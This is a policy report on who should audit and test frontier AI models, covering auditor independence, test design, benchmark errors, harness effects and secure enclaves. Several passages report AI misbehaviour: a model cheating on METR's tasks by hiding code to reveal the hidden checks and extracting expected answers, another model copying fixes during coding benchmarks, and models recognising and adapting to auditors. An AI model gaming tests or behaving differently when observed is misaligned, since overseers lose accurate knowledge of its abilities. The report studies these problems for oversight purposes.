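Accreditation gives a public body, or an organisation it trusts, some control over who can act as an auditor. The company may still choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor must meet certain conditions. Unlike a researcher with an open-ended contract, an auditor compares a company's work with agreed criteria, so whoever writes those criteria decides much of what the auditor will test.

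SB 813 and AB 1405, the California laws that created a credential for AI auditors, rely on a promise to reduce legal liability for developers that choose to be audited. This incentive should bring customers to accredited auditors, but it also makes the audit criteria more important. If the criteria were weak, a company could pass a test that revealed very little and get legal protection it hadn't earned.

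A credential is useful mainly for excluding auditors who are incompetent or have an obvious conflict of interest. Two competent auditors may still ask different questions unless someone also sets common criteria. The state could set them, and Newsom's November proposal for state baseline standards would move California towards that. The alternative is to let accredited organisations write their own criteria and compete. They could then change a bad test quickly, but a developer might choose the organisation whose test was easiest to pass.

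News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although their legislators are still learning what evaluators do. Anthropic backed SB 315 in Illinois, which The Decoder groups with California's SB 53 as a transparency bill. By June 2026 Amodei thought such bills were no longer enough. He called for compulsory tests by qualified third parties, covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could worsen the other risks. Under his proposal, a government agency could use the evaluators' evidence to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, which would leave an elected government responsible for the decision.

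### Objections to independent evaluators

An evaluator may depend on the company it judges even if it refuses payment, which is the most obvious problem. METR does not accept compensation for its assessments, but it receives access to models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR would lose much of what makes its work distinctive. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid unnecessary quarrels with a company, even without a threat.

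Embedded evaluators may also come to identify with the people around them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who join the staff for Friday drinks may start to see them as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". But Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents may be as useless to them as none. Keeping evaluators away from the staff would protect their independence, but they would learn much less. Rotating them between companies might be better, although developers would worry about their secrets reaching competitors.

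There are also few people who can do the work. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, since it can't check work that none of its members understands. METR has six people inside Anthropic and is also assessing OpenAI's largest training run. To keep trade secrets from leaking, the companies have discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would leave even fewer evaluators available just as six companies have promised to hire an auditor.

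Even good evaluators disagree about how to audit a frontier model, and no standard exists for doing it rigorously. A model that changes its behaviour for different people, as in Transluce's experiment, may also change it for an auditor. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they had recognised the person asking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models and that his field doesn't really know how to solve the problem. Chiodo wants to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that random samples don't help researchers anticipate new problems. Competition between methods may eventually settle such disagreements. Until then, a company that chooses its own evaluator can also choose the method most likely to produce a favourable result.

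### Accreditation, pooled funding and publication

Accreditation could deal with some of these conflicts. A public body could refuse to approve evaluators who own shares in a developer, and could require applicants to disclose other work for the companies they assess. Goodfire would be a difficult case. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, and thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion before Goodfire declined. A strict accreditor might allow Goodfire to help OpenAI improve its models but not to certify the result. However, the accreditor could not be too strict about experience, because almost no evaluators would qualify.

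Pooled funding would separate an evaluator's income from any one company's approval. Developers would pay into a common fund, and its managers would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator could then publish a damaging report on OpenAI without worrying that OpenAI would cancel its next contract. But the fund's managers would need protection too. If the companies appointed them, the conflict of interest would return, and if the White House did, evaluators could face the political pressure that has troubled CAISI. The fund also could not force a company to give evaluators access.

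Publication is easier to guarantee in a contract. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". That seems too strong, since an evaluator could endanger the public by publishing a working attack or a weapons recipe. A better rule might let an outside referee see the disputed passage and decide whether the danger or trade secret is real. Edwards expects companies to redact for political and commercial reasons, and a referee would make that harder.

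Even an evaluator with funding and the right to publish depends on the developer for access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. A legal right of access would matter most after an evaluator had published something the company disliked. Apollo's team is due to leave OpenAI after four months, and under the present arrangement OpenAI decides whether to invite it back.

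## Matching tests to designers: expertise and conflict of interest

The best designer for a safety test may depend on the danger being tested, because experts in nuclear weapons, network attacks and AI training have different skills and usually work for different employers. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifying which bodies are able to write a particular test, and then which of those are suitable. The memo recommends more support for outside evaluators, and some of its 15 authors worked for UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, which all write tests.

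### Four ways to develop a test

A government institute that writes a test alone can use classified material and has no product to protect, but the work is expensive and gives outside testers no experience. Writing the test jointly with outside experts adds skills but takes more coordination. CAISI's work with Scale AI on the chemistry benchmark DualChem resembles the joint approach. According to FedScoop, the two organizations announced their partnership in February 2025, 20 months before Scale published this first result.

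Governments, foundations and companies can instead give outsiders grants to develop tests independently. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reports that the British and American institutes used several tests from its grant programme to examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Grants let several groups try different methods, but the funder has less control over quality. AI developers can also write the tests themselves, voluntarily or because the law requires it. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they benefit from a favourable result.

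### The criteria and the sorting

Thurnherr and colleagues announce nine criteria for choosing among these approaches, but their list numbers only eight. The first four concern the danger and the others concern the method of testing:

1. Knowledge of the danger. Even a simple set of questions about viruses may take a virologist to write.
2. Secrecy. Some tests require classified material, though the authors warn against exaggerating this. Many biological tests measure ordinary skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.
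3. Urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, the quickest designer should write one.
4. Incentives. The worse the possible harm, the more important it is that the designer wants to prevent it.
5. Access to the model. A designer needs more access if the test must be adapted to one particular model, or if the developer plans to let anyone download and alter it.
6. Cost, including data, computing and experts' time.
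7. Knowledge of testing methods, such as prompting a model or studying its internal workings.
8. Ease of checking. A government can more safely adopt somebody else's test if it can find out whether the test works.

The worked examples also take into account how uncertain the danger is and how standardised the test is, although neither has its own entry in the list.

To choose who designs a test, an official first rules out any body that lacks the necessary expertise, security clearance, access or money. The official then asks which of the rest could produce an effective test fastest and which are independent enough, given the harm at stake. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the official also asks whether, and how quickly, a public body would notice a bad test.

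### Three tests

Applied to three very different tests, the criteria give roughly these answers:

| Criterion | Nuclear-weapons knowledge | Long simulated network attack | Whether a model hides its aims from its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | Mostly in government weapons laboratories | Spread across companies, agencies and universities | A small number of AI specialists |
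| Secrecy | Very high | Low, unless the test copies a secret network | Few state secrets, many trade secrets |
| Urgency | Moderate | High | Disputed |
| Possible harm | Extreme | Severe | Disputed, possibly extreme |
| Access needed | A model that does not refuse, on a secret system | A model that does not refuse, for many long runs | Training records, saved versions and internal workings |
| Cost | Moderate | High | High |
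| Knowledge of methods | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Ease of checking | Only for people with clearances | Fairly easy | Hard for everyone |

The first step almost settles who should write the nuclear test, because few people outside government have both the knowledge and the clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues reach the same conclusion about testing whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, which they assign to government institutes and "related public bodies". For a nuclear test, one such related body, the National Nuclear Security Administration, should write the questions, and the developer can do much of the engineering, as Anthropic did for the nuclear classifier. A university could write a test that covered only physics from published textbooks.

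Many more organizations could write the network test. The most similar example in the memo is a hacking test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Thurnherr and colleagues would fund several outside groups to develop such tests, and might also require companies to develop some that others can check. UK AISI built "The Last Ones" itself, which is also easy to defend under their criteria, because anyone with the simulation can see whether a model took over the network, and human experts can try the same attack to find out how hard it is.

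But if the designer adds an unpublished software flaw or copies a military network, the need for secrecy rules out most of the candidates, and the NSA becomes the obvious choice. Outside groups should still design the version without secret material, even though both versions test for hacking.

There may be no suitable designer for tests of whether a model has hidden aims. Thurnherr and colleagues note that deception is hard to assess without studying a model's internal workings, and the developer controls access to those. A few outside groups have the skill but can't start without permission. The developer has both the skill and the access, but it would rather find nothing, and if its test found nothing, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the model was honest or the test was poor. The developer shares some of the public's interest, since it has good commercial reasons to avoid a model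 that works against it, but that may not be enough if the harm could be extreme.

The memo suggests that a public body could require the developer to give outsiders access, or negotiate it for them, and that the outsiders could work on the company's own computers. Apollo Research has this kind of access at OpenAI, but by agreement with the company. Testers could also train a model to hide a known aim and see whether their test finds it. Success would be encouraging, though a model that acquired an aim by accident might hide it differently.

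### Conflicts between the criteria

The designer who can write a test soonest is often not the most independent one. If a new model might soon help people attack hospitals, its developer can probably write a test soonest, but the severity of the harm is also the best reason not to rely on the developer. Thurnherr and colleagues give no weights for such cases and say their framework is not detailed enough for every decision, so two officials who agree on the facts could still choose different designers.

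This conflict is likely to be common. Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024) warns that policymakers and companies overestimate how many good tests exist and underestimate how long new ones take to develop. An official who discovers the shortage late will have to choose whoever can build a test fastest. One compromise would be to use the company's test at first but set a date by which an independent body must replace it.

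Secrecy makes a test harder to check, because fewer people can notice a bad question. A public body with enough money can build expertise by hiring and training people. But a government that always leaves hacking tests to companies because they employ the experts may never acquire its own.

Officials can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing the work. According to the memo, developing a test includes describing the danger, writing the questions, finding ways to elicit the ability and setting the criteria for judging the result. A developer could use its knowledge of the model to work on elicitation, while someone without a product to sell sets the threshold for passing.

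### Auditing in nine industries

Thurnherr and colleagues adapted their method from *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of who checks dangerous or important products. The study compared eight American auditing regimes and one European one. It divided an audit into developing the rules and methods, collecting evidence, and judging that evidence. It then rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as possible harm, uncertainty, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information.

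| Regime | Average rating | Public body's role |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three stages |
| Safety of civil aircraft | 2.43 | All three stages |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three stages |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three stages, with much private help |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two stages |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | 1.86 | Rules only |
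| Credit ratings of securities | 1.50 | Rules only |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Rules only |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Rules only |
| Advanced AI | 1.70 to 2.86 | Undecided |

Public bodies do more where the ratings are higher. The paper derives a three-step logic from this pattern. A policymaker first asks whether an audit is critical, meaning that the danger is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive or the company's claims are expensive to check. If it is, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do the work. For less critical audits, the policymaker asks who already has the staff, skills and access to do them efficiently. The last step is to choose an auditor whose strengths match those needs.

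For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that require access to a model's internal workings or other sensitive information. Private auditors under public supervision could run ordinary benchmarks and check companies' governance and most of their security. They think all kinds of bodies would probably help develop the tests, so their study supports a public role in running and judging tests more clearly than in writing them.

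The evidence is suggestive at best. The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it, so a common arrangement could still be a bad one. Some of the ratings also rest on rough substitutes, such as the number of Google News results as an estimate of public interest in an industry's risks. Most importantly, the range for advanced AI runs from below the power grid to above nuclear plants, so readers can find support in the table whether they think AI is about as dangerous as a faulty power grid or worse than a nuclear accident.

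### Radio devices and company accounts

Private testers can work well in cases like radio devices, where there are far too many products for officials to test each one. Federal officials write the rules, but private bodies collect the evidence and decide whether a device complies. Officials supervise those bodies. Stein and colleagues estimate that this takes the equivalent of only eight full-time federal employees, seven at the Federal Communications Commission and one at NIST.

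A radio laboratory has much less room for judgement than an AI tester. The rules set limits on a device's emissions, and two competent laboratories that measure the same device should get similar numbers. A mistake is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The study doesn't report how many faulty devices pass, but officials can buy a device and test it again.

Company accounts are harder to check from outside. The company chooses and pays an accounting firm, which relies on records the company controls. Stein and colleagues cite the Enron scandal, in which auditors withheld information. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from it. The auditor had the expertise but also had reasons to keep its client happy, and investors could not repeat its work. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect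 the firms that audit public companies.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) draws on such failures to recommend public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on the other services an auditor can sell. It also notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies, so the people best qualified to audit a model may profit from its success.

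AI tests can resemble either case. A public benchmark for a released model is like a radio test, because others can repeat it. A search for hidden aims is more like an audit of accounts, since the developer controls the training records and outsiders may never see them. This difference is a good reason to leave more benchmarks to the market and to be stricter about who looks for hidden aims, even in the same model.

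Testing can also be partly public and partly private. Aircraft safety is one of the study's main examples of government testing, but aviation officials delegate some of the work to people and organisations outside the agency. Boeing's 737 MAX went through this system before two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019. An AI institute that relied on a developer's staff to run its tests could have a similar problem.

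### Staff and access for public testers

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of people for AI audits if the danger proved severe and a few companies continued to dominate the industry. They base this partly on the number of public auditors per billion dollars of revenue in other industries, which is about 29 for aircraft and 6.5 for medical devices. Applied to the American AI industry, whose 2024 revenue they put at $25 billion, those ratios give about 720 and 160 people. They call the estimates rough, and revenue is an odd guide to workload, since a company can double its sales without releasing another model.

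They also asked 11 experts how much work each kind of test requires. A simple automated benchmark might take one to three people for a week. For a severe danger, a deep test, such as a long attempt by experts to draw out a dangerous ability, might take 10 to 100 people for a month. An institute that ran deep tests for four dangers on six new models a year would need 20 to 200 people working all year. That estimate leaves out the work of designing new tests, as does the comparison with other industries.

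CAISSI can't afford anything close to the higher figure. Its regular $10 million budget would pay 55 to 67 people at the salaries the study lists for deep-learning engineers, leaving nothing for computing.

The access testers need varies as much as the staffing. For a benchmark, they usually need only to send a model questions and read its answers. A deep test may require them to inspect the model's internal workings or retrain it, and a study of its effects on society may require anonymous records of how people use it. Stein and colleagues want the law to guarantee public bodies the access they need, which CAISSI is not guaranteed now. They also want public bodies to see private auditors' information, partly because of the Enron scandal.

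### The frameworks and the events of 2026

Thurnherr and colleagues expected some tests to be done inside government because of secrecy, but they did not foresee an intelligence agency setting the threshold while the civilian institute's parent agency only gave advice. They treat government largely as a single actor whose advantage is independence. They don't consider whether a public body wants to use the models it tests, as the NSA does, or whether politicians might punish a tester for an unwelcome result.

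Their method would probably have had outside groups write most hacking tests and security agencies write those that depend on classified material. Under the order published in the Federal Register, by contrast, the NSA's director decides which models are covered, regardless of the other tests' results. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can't opt out of the agency's oversight, though the NSA would still need their help to test an unreleased model.

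Stein and colleagues studied only civilian audits, so they did not cover the NSA. In an appendix, they warn that politics, corruption or the hope of a later job in industry could compromise a public auditor. But the three-step logic leaves out these threats, so it would still assign a critical test to a public body whose leaders were under political pressure.

They also expected public concern to help such bodies grow. N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* describes growing public concern about AI, yet CAISI declined. Concern about hacking may instead have strengthened another public body, the NSA.

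Thurnherr and colleagues came closer to predicting CAISSI's troubles. They warned that an institute could lose its funding and become a "single point of failure", so they recommended a range of independent test writers with different funders. CAISSI kept its funding but lost much of its freedom to publish. The recommendation was still sound, because outside evaluators with their own access can publish when a government institute can't. But if they rely on the institute to negotiate that access, as the memo suggests they might, political pressure on the institute could affect them too.

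### Evidence that a sorting was wrong

Later tests can reveal that some designers were badly chosen. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes only the least that a model can do. If another team soon gets the same model to do something much more dangerous, with similar time and computing power, the first designer probably lacked some necessary skill or had a reason not to look hard. If no such result appears, that is weaker evidence in the designer's favour, because nobody else may have tried.

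Two groups with security clearances could separately write tests of a model's nuclear knowledge. If the same model did well on one test and badly on the other, officials would have reason to doubt that either group should work alone. Scientists without clearances could write a third test from published material. If its scores closely matched those of the classified tests across many models, much of the secrecy would be unnecessary and outsiders could take over more of the work.

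Comparing tests would also be useful for hacking. The government could run the same models through the NSA's benchmark and a simulation that outsiders wrote. If the NSA's test flagged a model that the simulation had passed, and the model later broke into well-defended systems in the way the NSA had predicted, that would support the agency's role. If the tests nearly always agreed, the case for letting a secret test decide would be much weaker. An auditor with a security clearance could make this comparison and publish how often the tests agreed without revealing the questions.

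Excessive caution is harder to detect because few people get the chance to show that a model is harmless once officials have restricted it. Officials could check some of these decisions by giving trusted defenders access to the model and recording whether it can do what the test predicted.

To compare how well teams detect hidden aims, someone could plant different aims in several models and ask the developer's team and an outside team to find them. If the outsiders did as well with less access, the developer would have a weaker claim to design the test. If they succeeded only after seeing the training records, officials would have a strong reason to require the developer to share them. Someone independent would have to design this comparison, because a developer could choose aims that its own staff already knew how to find.

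## Company benchmarks, public benchmarks and secret tests

Whoever writes a test must also decide who may see the questions. Public questions are easy to check, but they often leak into models' training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models, and another that found leaks inflate the scores of larger models more.

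The questions in a secret test are less likely to leak, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes. If a company wrote the test, outsiders also can't tell whether the company has trained its model on the questions.

A company can choose which results to report even when a test is secret. Trask and colleagues mention a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, and published only the best score. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have made the best score about two standard errors too high on average.

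The best-documented benchmark failures involve mathematics, programming and puzzles rather than weapons. They still matter for safety because OpenAI uses such benchmarks when deciding how dangerous a model is, and a classified test could have the same faults.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of original problems that each typically take a research mathematician several hours. Epoch kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models could not learn the answers.

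OpenAI had commissioned the 300 main problems and owned them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, most of them had the impression that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test.

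According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, OpenAI had the FrontierMath problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, including OpenAI's rivals and the public.

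This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the company had reported o3's score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the 50 held-out problems, The Decoder reported.

Even that check would detect only a large advantage. If a model whose developer hasn't seen the solutions can solve half the problems in both sets, its score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points on the 50 problems and about 3 points on the other 250. The two scores would have to differ by about 15 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the check would probably miss a gain of 5 or 10 points from seeing the solutions.

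The problems also contained many mistakes. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On 12 June it released a second version of the benchmark, which by then included a harder set called Tier 4. Epoch had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of the errors had lasted a year and a half, even though expert mathematicians had vetted the problems before Epoch used them.

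Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* collects posts by Epoch reporting that models' scores rose after the corrections, while their rankings stayed broadly the same. This makes sense, because a model that solves a problem correctly loses the point if the official answer is wrong. The errors mattered little to researchers who only wanted to rank models. But a tester who made the same mistake in a secret test of weapons knowledge would underestimate every model, and might pass a dangerous one.

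### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench is a public benchmark built from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a fault and the program from before the repair, and must change the program so that it passes hidden checks. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three engineers on each, and kept the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

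Even this careful selection left many bad problems. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes a new audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the checks demanded details that a correct repair did not need. One required the programmer to create a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned.
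- In 18.8%, the checks covered work that the description had left out. One described a single fault, but the checks covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

OpenAI also found that models had memorised parts of the benchmark. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some problems. Gemini 3 Flash could do this when given only a problem's identification number.

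Memory can help a model pass a faulty check. In one case, the checks required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a later version of the software and guessed that the hidden checks would require it. A better programmer who had never seen that version might have failed them.

About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty, and a model that solved all the others would score 83.6%. In July 2026, five months after OpenAI published the audit, CAISI still used SWE-bench Verified in its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in that assessment. Opus probably passed some of the faulty problems, but CAISI's margin of error is wide enough that the difference from 83.6% could be due to chance.

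### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI told developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Others switched too, including the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, which adopted it for its public dashboard to help "ground AI safety discussions", as it explained in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

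By early July 2026 OpenAI had audited this benchmark too and withdrawn its recommendation. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined them and a researcher made the final judgement on each, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers separately reviewed every suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives an overall estimate of about 30%.

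A broken task isn't necessarily an impossible one. OpenAI uses the word for four faults:

1. The checks insist on details that the instructions don't mention, so many correct solutions fail.
2. The instructions omit something that the checks require.
3. The instructions are misleading or contradict the checks.
4. The checks are too weak, so an incomplete solution can pass.

Weak checks raise scores and the other faults usually lower them, so a reader can't correct a score by adding or subtracting 30 points.

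The score does set some limits, however. Let *g* be the share of sound tasks that the model passed and *b* the share of broken ones. If 30% of the tasks are broken, then

0.7*g* + 0.3*b* = 0.803.

If the model passed every broken task (*b* = 1), *g* is about 0.72. If it passed every sound task (*g* = 1), *b* is about 0.34. The model therefore passed between 72% and 100% of the sound tasks, and at least a third of the broken ones. A score of 80.3% is 587 tasks out of 731, so the same calculation for each of the audit's counts gives:

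| Count of broken tasks | Sound tasks | Share of sound tasks passed | Fewest broken tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (agents and researcher) | 531 | 73% to 100% | 56 |
| 219 (OpenAI's rough 30%) | 512 | 72% to 100% | 75 |
| 249 (engineers) | 482 | 70% to 100% | 105 |

Weak checks can't explain all the passes on broken tasks. The engineers named weak checks as the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault usually makes them harder. On those, the model may have guessed what the original programmer did, which is fair, or it may have remembered or looked up the answer.

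There is evidence that models look up answers. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied fixes from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, reports that Cursor, which makes a rival coding model, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. When Cursor blocked the records and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if Opus had needed to copy every fix it retrieved, so it could apparently solve most of the tasks without copying.

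SWE-bench Pro can still show large changes. A model that scores 23.3% passed at most 33% of the sound tasks, while one that scores 80.3% passed at least 72%. Broken tasks alone can't explain that improvement, though copying may explain part of it. But two models that score 78% and 80% differ by only about 15 tasks, far fewer than the number of broken ones, so a buyer or regulator should not treat the second as better.

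OpenAI now wants more benchmarks that experts write privately, which would prevent much of the memorising. But OpenAI could audit Scale AI's benchmark only because the tasks were public. If Scale AI had kept all the tasks secret, its rivals and customers might still be relying on the scores.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Testers can also disagree about a model when the questions are sound. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games in which players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra on games it keeps separate from its public ones.

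With the Standard harness, every company's model works in the same way. It can write notes and decide which ones to carry forward through a game. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

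| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000.

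Many people then compared results from different harnesses. News reports set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which ARC Prize had tested on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's coverage had made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, both on the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement. On its launch page, OpenAI quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt as saying that Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The quotation doesn't mention that this figure comes from the Provider Adapter.

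Both scores are accurate, and ARC Prize will continue to report both. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies. For a safety test, the higher score may matter more, since a criminal would use whatever features the developer sells. If a government ran a hacking test on one plain harness to be fair to every company, it could badly underestimate what customers could do. A developer that wanted to avoid restrictions would have a reason to support using the plain harness.

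### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tried to measure how long a programming task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. It then estimates how long people would need for tasks that the model would complete half the time.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in a trial submission that revealed the checks it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the result in three ways:

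| Treatment of cheating | Task length completed half the time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same attempts. If METR counts cheating as success, Sol seems to do well even on the longest tasks, so METR has to guess how much longer tasks would have to be for the model to fail half the time. If METR excludes the attempts with cheating, it has no results for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval becomes very wide.

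Each rule for scoring cheating is also unfair in some way. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success would credit Sol with work it did not do. But in a test of hacking, finding a way around the rules can be the ability that worries people.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that judgement partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

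Keeping the questions from OpenAI would not have prevented this, because Sol found the answers during the test. METR noticed because it examined what the model had done, and outsiders can judge the problem because METR published all three results. If it had reported only "11.3 hours", readers would have had no reason to suspect that another defensible rule would give 71 hours.

### Held-out questions and NIST's testbed

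Even if an outside organisation holds the questions, the developer may see them during the test. Evaluators usually test an unreleased or proprietary model by sending it questions over the internet, which arrive on the developer's computers in readable form. Developers often promise not to keep the questions, but evaluators have little way to check, and even an honest company might save some by accident and later train on them. Evaluators can avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but developers rarely hand over their most valuable models.

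NIST now offers to act as a neutral host for AI tests. On 24 July 2026 it opened its AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which one organisation supplies a task and unpublished data, and others volunteer models. According to the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), NIST runs the tests and publishes each model's name, score and margin of error. It protects the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that isn't secret.

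The programme began with three tests and results from a single model. The tests involve images of quantum devices, genetic data and events in videos, so none measures a danger such as hacking. NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. It warns in its *FAQs* that people should not expect a model that scores well on these tasks to score similarly on new ones.

A neutral host can give every model the same questions and scoring rule, and can stop a company from publishing only its favourite result, but it can't guarantee that the official answers are right. Epoch kept its problems private and tested models itself, yet 42% of the problems contained errors. NIST would need someone other than the data's owner to check the problems for errors.

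### Tests inside a secure enclave

Arrangements for outside testing usually protect the developer's secrets better than the tester's, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. A secure enclave can protect both. It is a computer whose processor encrypts everything in its memory, with keys that even the computer's owner can't read. Trask and colleagues describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one:

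1. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch it off but gets no other special power.
2. The processor produces a signed set of fingerprints, short codes that would change if anyone altered the software. The manufacturer's certificate shows that the signature came from a genuine chip.
3. Both parties build the same software from its public source code and check that the fingerprints match. If they don't, somebody has substituted different software.
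4. The developer sends the model and the evaluator sends the questions, both encrypted. The enclave runs code only after both have approved it.
5. The enclave returns the scores and shuts down.

Either side may also want to hide part of its code. The enclave can then restrict the hidden code to an approved list of basic operations, none of which can send data out.

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tried an early version with Anthropic and UK AISI. They used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of public biology data, so neither side risked a real secret. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on and running the test took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing.

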